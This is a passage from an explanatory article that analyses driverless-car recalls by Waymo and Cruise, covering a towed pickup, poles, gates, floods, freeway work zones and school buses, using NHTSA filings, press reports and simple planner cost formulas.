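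The pickup could endanger more cars than the bus because the hazard lasted longer. The bus blocked the view of its own front and braked within a few seconds, so only one car was exposed. The pickup stayed at its angle for as long as the tow truck kept driving, so any Waymo car that came up behind it in the wrong lane was at risk. Two did, on different streets and at speeds 12 mph apart, and both hit it, which suggests the failure didn't depend on fine details of the approach.

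An encounter with such a combination may well be "exceptionally rare", as Waymo called it, but once one tow truck is on the road in that state, the number of collisions depends on how many Waymo cars are nearby. The denser the fleet, the more cars a single odd scene can affect, as happened again in 2026, when several Waymo cars entered the same freeway closure.

The two Phoenix collisions happened two minutes apart, too close together for a software update to prevent the second. Only an immediate warning could have helped, either from the struck car to the others or from staff directing the fleet away from the tow truck. Waymo mentioned no such warning in its accounts of that day.

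### The fixes, and whether they held

But identical software also means one correction can repair every car. Both companies had updated their whole fleets before they filed their recall reports.

| | Towed pickup (Waymo, 24E-013) | Jointed bus (Cruise, 23E-029) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 444 | 300 |
| Collisions | Two, on December 11, 2023 | One, on March 23, 2023 |
| Fleet update | December 20, 2023 to January 12, 2024 | March 25, 2023 |
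| Cause of the defect | "NR" (not reported) | "NR" (not reported) |
| Remedy | A new software release | A new software release |

Waymo began its update nine days after the collisions and finished it 23 days later. It discussed the case with NHTSA five times before its internal Safety Board decided in February 2024 to file a recall. Cruise took two days to write, test and install its fix, and four more to decide on a recall.

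It isn't clear from the filings whether either fix was new training, a changed rule or both. Cruise took two days, which is a short time to collect examples, retrain a large model and check it, so it may have changed the code it had introduced in January. This is a guess, because a small adjustment to a trained model can also be quick. Nine days would have been enough for Waymo to retrain a model or change a rule.

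Training on simulated pickups at many angles would teach the software to handle pickups, while a general rule for vehicles that face one way and move another might also help with a car sliding on ice or a trailer that has started to swing. NHTSA's public summaries describe both defects more broadly than the collisions alone would suggest. Its summary for Cruise, in a letter, covers "buses and tractor trailers", although the only collision involved a bus. Cruise said its tests indicated that "this specific issue" would not recur, which is a narrower claim than one about all jointed vehicles.

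There is hardly any evidence on whether Cruise's fix would have lasted. Cruise reported no other collisions from the fault, but its driverless cars were off the road before the end of the year. NHTSA later noted that the company had stopped doing business and that no version of its system was operating on public roads.

Waymo's fix has had a much longer test. By February 2024, the company had driven over 10 million driverless miles and had reported one such tow truck. At that rate, its cars would have met roughly 25 more by June 2026, when the total was 271 million miles. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one event, and the real number could be anywhere from one or two to more than a hundred. Still, there is no known later report of a Waymo car hitting an angled, towed vehicle.

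NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in May 2024, but it concerned collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and cars that seemed to disobey traffic controls. NHTSA closed the case after 14 months, citing two other Waymo recalls, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

A similar incident happened in Phoenix in October 2025. A Waymo car stopped behind a flatbed truck parked partly in its lane, then clipped the flatbed while steering around it at 1 mph, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-11836* (2025). The truck was standing still, so the car more likely misjudged the gap than the truck's movement.

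The other incident, in Waymo's *Report 30270-15194* (2026), came closer to testing the old weakness in path prediction. In May 2026, a camping trailer came loose from a pickup on a San Francisco hill and rolled backwards toward a Waymo car. The car stopped, and the trailer hit it. A runaway trailer is about as unusual as an angled pickup, and the car did yield to it. But stopping for something coming straight at the car takes less prediction than judging whether a truck will leave its lane. Crash reports also leave out encounters in which a car predicted wrongly but braked in time, so the absence of another collision is better evidence about the car as a whole than about its path prediction.

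## Poles, chains and floodwater

Utility poles, locked gates and pools of water in dips don't move, so a car approaching one has no path to predict, unlike with a truck towed at an angle, which is hard to predict because it moves. Waymo's cars still drove into all three kinds of obstacle between 2022 and 2026, and the company filed recall reports on poles, on gates and chains, and on floods.

These cases are the closest the American filings come to novel objects. A driverless car that hits something odd may have detected it and misjudged the danger, though people tend to assume that the car failed to detect it. The two faults need different repairs. If the sensors or the classifier missed the hazard, better sensing or more training examples should help. If the system detected the hazard but misjudged the danger, training it on more pictures of the same hazard might change nothing.

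### A pole with a low damage score

On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car with nobody aboard was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The crash damaged the car but injured nobody. According to The Drive, poles stood at street level along the alley, inside yellow lines.

Waymo reported the defect 20 days later, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles. It listed four conditions that all had to hold for a collision with a pole or something like one:

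1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided.

A system can't score an object it hasn't detected, so the second condition means the car had detected something where the pole stood and drove into it anyway.

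Waymo hasn't explained how it calculates the score, but it's easy to see why a car would need one. Streets are full of things that a car can safely touch, such as a plastic bag, a drift of leaves or a twig hanging over the lane. A car that stopped for all of them would hardly get anywhere, and other drivers would keep running into the back of it. The planner therefore needs an estimate of what contact would cost. In the simplest version, the car should avoid an object if

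p × D > C,

where p is the probability that the object is solid, D is the damage if it is, and C is the cost of a needless stop or swerve. If hitting a pole is a thousand times as bad as a needless swerve, the car should steer around anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being a pole.

On that reasoning, a low score for a real pole is a large error. The software may have misclassified the pole as something soft, or it may have classified it correctly and assigned it the wrong score. Waymo's description fits both explanations, as does its statement to The Robot Report that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue".

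The missing road edge mattered because a car that detects the edge usually doesn't need the damage score to avoid a pole. Most utility poles stand behind a curb, so a car that treats the curb as a boundary will miss them even if it rates them all as harmless. The alley had no curb and no edge in the map, so only the damage score could have kept the car from hitting the pole. The scoring error could have been in the software for a long time without causing a crash, since a car would rarely have depended on the score. The fourth condition mattered for a similar reason, since a trash can beside the pole might have prevented the crash.

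The four conditions tend to occur together. An alley with poles at street level always meets the first condition, and any car that stops there for a passenger may meet the third. Waymo told NHTSA that it added the hard edges to make the map meet Waymo's own specifications near poles, so the map had lacked an edge that the specifications already required.

None of this makes the pole a novel object, since few things on a street are more familiar. It's closer to an unusual configuration, a pole on the wrong side of where the curb would be. (Uber's test cars had a related mishap before the Tempe crash, when one of them hit a bent bollard.)

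Waymo installed new software in every car between May 29 and June 3, and by June 6 every car was using the corrected map. The software change applied to "pole or pole-like permanent objects", so Waymo seems to have corrected a whole category. The map change works only where somebody has drawn the road edge, but it protects the car even if the software assigns the wrong damage score again.

### Sixteen collisions with gates and chains

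Two days after the pole crash, NHTSA sent Waymo a list of 31 incidents and asked for an explanation of each. The list, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), included the pole crash and incidents involving gates and chains. The agency wrote that several of the collisions were with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

A year later, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles to address collisions with gates and chains. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company counted seven collisions that NHTSA had raised and nine more that Waymo had reported to the agency. They occurred between December 2022 and December 2024, and none caused an injury.

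Waymo blamed either the way its system had detected the barrier or the way it had reacted, but the filing doesn't divide the 16 collisions between these two causes. Waymo later used similar wording about freeway roadworks in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), citing wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognize the construction zone.

A chain across a driveway could plausibly cause either fault. Lidar scans a scene in lines. If the lines are 0.2 degrees apart, which is an illustrative figure, then at 30 meters the gap between them is

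30 × tan 0.2° ≈ 0.10 meters.

A level chain 2 centimeters thick would fall between the lines in about four scans out of five. At 10 meters the gap is 3.5 centimeters and more than half of the scans would hit the chain. A car entering a driveway at 15 mph needs about 7.5 meters to stop with ordinary braking, so it should normally get some measurements of the chain in time to stop. But those measurements would be a few isolated points at bumper height, and software that discards stray points from rain or insects might discard these too. In that case it's hard to say whether the car failed to detect the chain or detected and dismissed it.

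Gates are different because a closed gate is large and solid. The map is one possible explanation. If it shows a lane running through a gateway, the system may expect the way to be clear because it was clear when Waymo mapped it. Waymo hasn't said whether this happened. NHTSA had asked for video of each incident, matched with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, which would show which fault caused each collision.

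Neither object is rare per mile in a city with many parking lots and apartment complexes. Waymo said its own safety process had identified its handling of barriers like these as something to improve before NHTSA began to investigate. The decisive software release came on November 7, 2024, 23 months after the first collision on NHTSA's list, and reached the whole fleet on December 26.

The last collision that Waymo counted, on December 11, happened midway through that rollout. The company didn't say whether the car already had the new software, so it's unclear whether the collision happened despite the fix. Waymo claimed only that the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, which is reasonable for a problem with more than one cause but hard for an outsider to check.

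When NHTSA closed its investigation in 2025, it cited two recalls, those for poles and gates. By then it had 367 reports, including 109 of crashes and one of an injury, according to CarComplaints.com's *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

### A flood the car had detected

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported that the water swept the car into Salado Creek. Electrek (2026) counted this as the second flood incident in the city within two weeks.

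Among these cases, this is the clearest example of a hazard that the system detected and misjudged. The software had already registered that the water might be too deep to cross. Waymo likewise said that on higher-speed roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo left the cause blank, so the reason for slowing down can only be inferred. Most water on roads is in puddles, and slowing down is the right way to drive through them. Stopping in a 40 mph lane is dangerous because of the traffic behind, so slowing down may have been a compromise between driving on and stopping. This works well for many hazards because a slower car has more time to identify them. If a pedestrian might step off the curb, for example, a car that slows down can soon detect whether she does. But a car that slows down in front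 of a flood still detects only a flat surface, and it gets little information about the depth until its wheels are in the water.

### Why the surface doesn't show the depth

A sensor 2 meters above the road looks at water 30 meters ahead at an angle of less than 4 degrees. At that angle, calm water reflects about two-thirds of the light that hits it, so a camera mostly records a reflection of the sky and the buildings beyond. Most of a lidar pulse bounces off the surface away from the car, and the rest scatters in the mud. Radar doesn't help much, since water also reflects radio waves strongly. The sensors can detect the water, partly because of these odd reflections, but they get hardly any signal from the road underneath.

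A rough calculation shows how much depth matters. A car floats when it displaces its own weight of water. For a car of 2,200 kilograms with an underside of 8 square meters, that takes

2,200 / (1,000 × 8) ≈ 0.28 meters

of water above the floor. With 17 centimeters of ground clearance, the car floats in about 45 centimeters. A current can move it in less, because the tires lose their grip as the water takes the weight off them. Ten centimeters would hardly bother the same car, and from 30 meters away the two depths can look identical.

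A car's best clue to the depth of floodwater is probably its map. Still water is level, so if the car can find the water's edge and its map has accurate road heights, it can calculate the depth at any point by subtracting the height of the road from the height of the waterline. On a road that falls by 3%, the water is 45 centimeters deep only 15 meters past the edge, a distance a car doing 20 mph covers in 1.7 seconds. Waymo's cars carry detailed maps, though the company hasn't said whether they use them this way. The method fails in the worst floods because fast water isn't level, and AccuWeather notes that water which looks shallow can hide washed-out pavement, stalled vehicles and strong currents.

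Electrek pointed out that human drivers also underestimate the depth of floodwater and drive in when they shouldn't. Most drivers can follow a simple rule, though, and turn around when they can't tell how deep the water is. Waymo's car registered that uncertainty but didn't turn around.

### Keeping the cars away from water

On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from places that might flood. By the end of that day, it had applied the restrictions to every affected car. Waymo called this an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one. NHTSA replied on May 11, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo had to submit an amended recall report describing the remedy.

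The restrictions made a car less likely to encounter deep water, but only if someone or something predicted the flood in time. They did not change how the car behaved once it reached the water.

On May 20, one weather station in Atlanta recorded 4.27 inches of rain between 3:50 and 5:50 p.m., according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). An empty Waymo car got stuck on North Avenue at about 6 p.m. A company spokesperson told FOX 5 Atlanta that the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's own triggers had taken effect.

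In WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in metro Atlanta* (2026), Waymo said that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". The water came almost to the top of its wheel wells. The software may have stopped for the water this time, as it had failed to do in San Antonio, and the water may then have risen around the car. A woman whose own car got stuck beside it said the water was rising very fast. The car may instead have driven in and been unable to go further. Waymo didn't specify in its statement which had happened.

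The failure of a second Waymo car is harder to excuse. Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, was riding in it and filmed it driving into one flooded street after another before it left her stranded. The problem had recurred exactly a month after the interim remedy, in a city where the restrictions depended on a forecast that came too late. Many human drivers also lost their cars to the water that afternoon, but Waymo had already issued a recall over flooding.

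Within days Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, AccuWeather reported. The company also said it would refine its rules for heavy rain and limit access to areas prone to flash floods.

### Is there a final remedy?

Waymo says it had fixed the flood issues by October, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). When the company began carrying passengers in San Antonio again in September, CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported that new software made the cars better at detecting floodwater and adjusting their route, and that weather alerts were now faster. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reported that the service opened to everyone in the city on October 14.

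No amended recall report with a final remedy appears to be public, though, so the claim rests on Waymo's statements to the press. "Better detection" is also an odd description of the repair, because the car in April had detected the water. It would make sense if "detect" includes judging whether the car can get through, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

Heavy rain flooded streets across San Francisco on November 18, giving the new software a hard test. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* described one Waymo car blocking a flooded intersection beside the Panhandle park and another disabled in the water on Bayshore Boulevard. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reported that another car stopped in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went around it, and that one idled in the road and told its passenger to stay inside. Waymo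 halted the service at about 11 a.m.

These cars stopped, whereas the one in San Antonio had driven on. That may be progress, since a blocked intersection is much better than a car in a creek. It's also what we'd expect from the formula for the damage score. If a company makes its cars avoid water at a lower probability of danger, they will also stop for more water they could have crossed. Only a better estimate of the depth reduces both unnecessary stops and drives into dangerous water. The press accounts and videos don't show whether the cars in San Francisco stopped out of caution or because the water had disabled them, though the car on Bayshore Boulevard suggests that at least one had gone in too far.

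Five days later Waymo paused its Bay Area service again, this time before the storms arrived. The company wrote that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). It also wanted to leave the streets clear for emergency crews. Seven months after the accident, Waymo still relied in large part on keeping its cars away from water.

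### Hazards the software may not have recognized

Waymo's own filings show that the system had detected the hazard in the pole and flood cases. The best candidates for a true failure to recognize something are incidents with much thinner evidence.

In August 2023 a Cruise car drove into freshly poured concrete at a construction site in San Francisco and got stuck. Wet concrete is a good candidate for a novel surface. It is gray and flat like the road around it, and its only dangerous property is its softness, which cameras, lidar and radar don't measure, so the car could have detected the surface and still labeled it as road. But the evidence is limited to press reports, photographs and brief statements, with no recall report or published log. City officials said at the time that cones and workers with flags had marked off the site. If so, the car failed at least partly because it didn't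 recognize that the road was closed.

Two years later, in August 2025, a robotaxi from Apollo Go, the service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger aboard. A hole is harder to detect from a distance than an object of the same size. A sensor 2 meters high that looks across a pit 3 meters wide from 30 meters away can see only the top of the far wall, down to

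3 × 2 / 30 = 0.2 meters

below the rim. From that distance the pit is a thin strip where the ground seems to be missing, and 30 meters is about what a car needs to stop from 30 mph with ordinary braking. Closer up the gap becomes obvious to lidar, so a slow car should have time to stop. Again the public record is mostly press reports and video, with no published account of what the car's sensors recorded. It therefore can't show whether the software missed the hole, or detected a gap and treated it as missing data.

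In one of the stranger of the 31 incidents on NHTSA's list, a Waymo car in Phoenix repeatedly left its lane on May 13, 2024, while following a towed tree. The source is an Instagram video. Trees are normally fixed at the side of the road, so software that classified this one correctly might still have had no suitable response to a tree moving down the street ahead of the car. The tree would then be an unusual configuration, like the pickup towed backwards. If the software found no label for the load at all, the tree could instead be a novel object. The recall reports on poles and on gates don't mention the incident.

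## Closed freeway lanes, 2026

Closed freeway lanes usually contain only things driverless cars have encountered before, such as cones, arrow signs, trucks and people in bright vests. Yet between April and November 2026, at least 24 Waymo cars drove into closed lanes or onto closed ramps. Waymo tried three times to prevent this while keeping its cars on freeways, and after each attempt, more cars entered closed lanes or ramps. Of the failures in the public record, this one comes closest to a repeated test of a fix.

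Waymo's passenger service was fairly new to freeways. It began using them in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Miami followed in May 2026 and Austin in September.

### Thirteen cars in the spring

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Road crews had planned these closures, according to Waymo's recall report 26E035, which NHTSA published. A Waymo safety committee began reviewing the events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of closures.

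On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. These cars were already on the freeway, whereas the Phoenix cars had driven past signs at a ramp. A mitigation that helps cars avoid closed ramps may do little to stop them from moving sideways into closed lanes. Waymo hasn't said whether its systems had advance notice of the May closure.

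Elliot Slade and his fiancée were probably in one of the seven. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes his account of a ride from San Mateo to San Francisco. Lanes were merging, one had disappeared, and other cars were "all over the place". There were construction signs and police lights ahead, and the Waymo car sped up. The police chased it until it left the freeway for a residential neighborhood. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post in which Slade also described the car swerving near huge trucks. A frightened passenger's account is less reliable than a data log, but Slade described a car that was dodging traffic and didn't slow down for the roadworks.

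Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19. Its decision to file a recall followed on June 8.

### Two causes that look the same from outside

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, every Waymo car then able to drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel. Waymo attributed the problem to software that could fail to recognize the construction zone, give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

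Either fault puts the car in the same closed lane, but they occur in different parts of the system. Suppose the car is in an open lane and a truck starts to merge into it. The lane on the other side has cones along its edge. In a simplified planner, the car moves over if

p × K < H,

where p is the probability that the lane is closed, K is the harm of driving in a closed lane, and H is the expected harm of staying put beside the truck.

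Suppose H is 20 and K should be 100. A car that is 90% sure the lane is closed gets 90 on the left side and stays out. If it fails to recognize the closure and puts the probability at 5%, it gets 5 and moves into the lane. The planner has then made a sensible choice based on a wrong estimate. If the car is 90% sure but its designers set K at 10, it gets 9 and also moves into the lane. In that case the estimate is right, but the low K makes the planner rank its options wrongly.

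Correcting K would not keep the car that failed to recognize the closure out of the closed lane. The designers would have to set K above 400 to do that by raising K alone. The car would then not escape a real hazard by moving into any lane it rated 5% likely to be closed, which might include a lane with one stray cone.

Waymo described the Phoenix events as failures to recognize the signs. It kept the "and/or" for the Bay Area events, so it isn't clear how many of the seven cars had each fault. The ranking error can't easily explain the whole episode. A careful driver might swerve into an empty closed lane for a second or two to avoid a truck, but a car that had recognized the closure would normally slow down at once, and Waymo's defect description is that the cars may "enter and drive at speed". So some of them probably either hadn't recognized the zone or had no suitable response to being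 inside one. This is an inference from the wording, since Waymo hasn't published the logs.

### What the June remedy changed

Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and had updated every affected car by June 29. In the first version of the report, which NHTSA dates June 17, Waymo briefly described the remedy as improvements still to come. It gave the details in an amended version on July 2.

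Two of the software changes matched the two causes. The cars got better at recognizing freeway construction zones, and the planner gave those zones higher priority relative to other hazards.

A third change made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, which limits the damage when the other two changes fail. Braking at 4 meters per second squared, a car needs about 106 meters to stop from 65 mph but only 31 meters from 35 mph. Slowing down also makes more sense here than at the flooded road in San Antonio, because a car that drives slowly past a row of cones gathers more evidence about the closure.

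Waymo also improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles when a car may be in a construction zone, which seems relevant to a ride like Slade's.

The remaining changes were operational. Waymo improved its process for finding out about planned closures and keeping cars away from them, which addresses what happened in Phoenix. This can work even if the car recognizes none of the signs, but it depends on accurate notice of when and where a closure begins. Waymo also gave its remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. That can help get a car out, but it's too slow to keep one from going in. If a person needs ten seconds to look at the scene and respond, a car at 65 mph travels 290 meters in that time.

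### When the cars went back

Sources disagree by about a month on when freeway driving resumed. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on July 29, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives the same date for the first city, Phoenix. On July 30 Barmann expected the Bay Area to follow within days, while KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported that service had already resumed in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

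The most likely explanation for the dates is that Waymo sent cars onto freeways without paying passengers in June and reopened the service to the public in late July, but Waymo didn't state in its report who was in the cars in June. The choice of starting date affects the estimate of how long the fix lasted. The first period in which Waymo later counted new incidents began on October 1, about 14 weeks after June 25 but only nine weeks after July 29.

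### Eleven more in the autumn

Waymo's second freeway recall, 26E086, lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reported that the November 9 incidents came three days after Waymo changed where its cars could operate, to reduce their exposure to freeway closures. All three cars drove through areas marked off with cones.

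| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars | Last measure Waymo had taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 | None reported |
| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 | None reported |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Operational mitigations after April 19 |
| October 1 to November 6 | US 101 near Burlingame for three; not reported for the rest | 8 | June software and operational changes |
| November 9 | Not reported | 3 | Narrower operating area from November 6 |

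The row for October and early November assumes that the three cars near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, were among the eight. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), dated that event to November 5 in an Associated Press story published by The Straits Times as *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, put it in the previous week, which would fit the November 9 event, also involving three cars.

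Groveman's date is more likely to be right. KQED also reported that a Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break that week, and Groveman dated that attempt to November 6. The two groups of three cars were four days apart, so they are easy to confuse. Accounts of the Burlingame cars also differ on the number of incidents. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes separate occasions, while the DMV described one incident.

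It is unclear from the number of cars that entered closed lanes whether the June remedy helped. Thirteen did so in the roughly six months between the launch of freeway rides and the May pause, and 11 in the three and a half months after public service resumed. The monthly rate rose, but Waymo doesn't publish its freeway mileage, and it had added Austin in the meantime. If the remedy had halved the number of entries per freeway mile while the mileage tripled, the monthly count would still have risen by half. The total of 13 is also a minimum, because Waymo's committee considered "these and other events" before it restricted freeway driving in May.

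The remedy may have reduced the risk per mile, but it didn't remove the defect. Reducing the cars' exposure on November 6 didn't prevent three more entries within three days.

### The ban and the second recall

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on November 11. The order, which became public six days later, covers both passenger service and driverless testing and has no end date. Freedom Bunker notes that rules the DMV adopted in April let it place targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet, so it could close the freeways to Waymo without barring it from the state's other roads.

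Groveman's reason was "recurring incursions" into zones where workers and equipment were present. He noted that the November events came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May ones. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, CBS News reported. Waymo can continue testing with a person behind the wheel.

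Waymo then went beyond the DMV's requirement and took its driverless cars off freeways in every market. It filed the second recall on November 19, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The June recall had covered only the fifth generation because, Waymo said, its other cars couldn't drive on freeways without a person. The wider recall suggests that Waymo no longer thinks the problem is confined to one generation, though it hasn't said whether any of the 11 cars belonged to the sixth.

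On November 30, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy and that keeping the cars off freeways was the only measure in force.

Waymo's account is less alarming than the DMV's. The company says the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. It told Reuters that they arose in unusual circumstances, and a spokesperson called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo also described the two recalls it filed that day as standard steps in improving its technology.

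The absence of collisions is good news but weak evidence of safety. If each entry had an independent 24% chance of causing a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of no collisions in 11 entries. This is enough to rule out a very high risk per entry, but not a risk of one in ten. Waymo's good overall crash rate doesn't resolve the DMV's concern either, because one car that hits a road crew at freeway speed can kill several people, and the statistics may not reflect that risk until such a crash happens.

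"Isolated" is fair if it means rare per trip. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so 11 bad ones over several months is a tiny share. But the incidents were clustered in time. If Groveman's date is right, 18 of the 24 fell on four days, with five, seven, three and three cars. The angled pickup in Phoenix had already shown this kind of correlated failure on a smaller scale.

### Common roadworks, new layouts

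Roadworks are not rare per mile, since a large fleet must pass some every day. The objects in them are also familiar. Cones are among the easier things for a driving system to learn because they are designed to be noticed and look much the same everywhere.

The closure itself is harder to recognize because the software has to treat the cones as a line rather than as separate objects. US guidance lets road crews space cones along a closed lane up to two feet apart for every mile per hour of the speed limit. At 65 mph, that is a cone every 130 feet (40 meters), and a car passes from one to the next in 1.4 seconds. About 99% of the line between the open lane and the closed one is bare pavement. A car that treated each cone as a separate obstacle could change lanes briskly through a gap without touching anything.

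The map and the lane markings add to the difficulty because both still show an ordinary lane. The crew may move the cones by the next day, so a car can't learn the layout of a particular closure the way it can learn an intersection.

This makes the case an unusual configuration. It's less clearly a case of rule ambiguity, because cones override painted lanes and the car should normally stay out. Waymo's second cause adds a conflict between obeying a clear rule and avoiding a hazard, so the system has to judge how bad the hazard must be before it may break the rule.

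*Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) shows work zones where the correct path crosses a double yellow line. A car that never crossed a line would get stuck there. The software therefore has to leave its lane more readily when cones direct it to and less readily when cones forbid it, and the difference between those two scenes may be the angle of a row of cones.

### Other companies' cars in work zones

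Waymo's freeway cases are the best documented, but other companies' vehicles have also failed in work zones. Ghosh and colleagues compiled publicly reported work-zone failures from 2022 to 2026 across several commercial systems. Vehicles ignored workers directing traffic, hit emergency vehicles, got boxed in by construction equipment and merged into oncoming traffic. One drove into wet concrete, as the Cruise car in San Francisco had done. The list also includes fatal accidents that led regulators to act.

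The collection of incidents compiled by Ghosh and colleagues can't be used to rank companies, because it draws on news reports and social media videos and mixes driverless cars with driver-assistance systems, where a person is supposed to be in charge. Ghosh and colleagues also caution that a company with a larger fleet has more chances to appear in it. Human drivers have deadly crashes in work zones too. The paper cites NHTSA's figure of 898 deaths in US construction and maintenance zones in 2023, when people drove nearly every vehicle on the road.

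The paper's experiments are more informative about the cause. Ghosh and colleagues turned dashcam videos of people driving through roadworks into simulated scenes and tested research planners on 2,201 of them from 17 American cities. The simulator gave each planner the true position of every object, so the planners couldn't fail by missing a cone. They were scored out of 100 on measures such as avoiding collisions, staying on the permitted road and making progress. The researchers kept only scenes in which the human driver's recorded path scored above 90.

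The three planners that learn purely from driving data scored between 17.7 and 32.7. A planner built from hand-written rules scored 53.0, and a learned planner with a rule-based safety layer scored highest, at 57.5. Removing all other traffic raised the best score only to 62.2, so the layout of the roadworks caused most of the difficulty.

One comparison comes close to what Waymo's cars did. Under strict scoring, which permitted only the lanes that the human driver had used, the best planner left the permitted area in 17.8% of scenes. When the researchers allowed every lane on the map, the figure fell to 1.2%, so nearly all of those errors put the car in a lane that looked normal on the map but that the human had avoided. The human may have avoided some of these lanes for reasons other than a closure, so the strict figure probably overstates how often the planner entered closed lanes.

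Ghosh and colleagues retrained the weakest planner on work-zone scenes. Data from one city improved its score across all 17 cities, and data from ten cities gave most of the available gain. With data from all 17, the planner only matched another that had scored 24.0 without such training. That score is less than half that of the hand-written rules.

None of these planners runs a commercial robotaxi, and the videos come from daytime drives in good weather, while crews often close freeway lanes at night. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether scores in their simulator predict performance on real roads. But the planners had the exact position of every cone and still used the wrong lanes, a reason to doubt that better detection alone would have kept Waymo's cars out of closed lanes.

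## Stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

A school bus stopped for children is easier to interpret than a row of cones, because its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out on an arm from the driver's side. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for such a bus on a two-lane road without a median. State laws differ only for wider or divided roads. The scene is also common, since Waymo said its cars had "thousands" of encounters with school buses every week. Yet in the autumn of 2025 its cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove past while the stop arm was still out.

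A case in Atlanta on September 22, 2025, alerted the regulator. A driverless Waymo car came out of a side street on the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then swung right to avoid the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove down the road along its whole left side. It passed close to students who were getting off, and it passed the stop arm and the crossing arm, a bar at the front of the bus that keeps children from walking too close to it.

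### An old feature and a new release

Waymo explained the behavior in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps a car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This is sensible in ordinary traffic, because a robotaxi stopped in front of a bus can delay everyone aboard. The feature existed before the trouble with school buses began.

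On August 20, 2025, Waymo released a software update that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet had it by mid-September. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. An existing feature then moved the car out of the way by driving it past the bus.

In a simplified planner, the car moves off if

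q × B > S,

where q is the probability that it is blocking a priority vehicle, B is the cost of blocking one, and S is the cost of passing a stopped school bus. Suppose B is 50 and S is 20. If the old software puts q at 0.1, the left side is 5 and the car stays. If the new software puts q at 0.6, the left side is 30 and the car goes. Nobody has touched the feature or either cost. S was too low all along, but this did no harm while q stayed small. The pole in the Phoenix alley exposed a hidden error in a similar way, because cars had rarely depended on the damage score.

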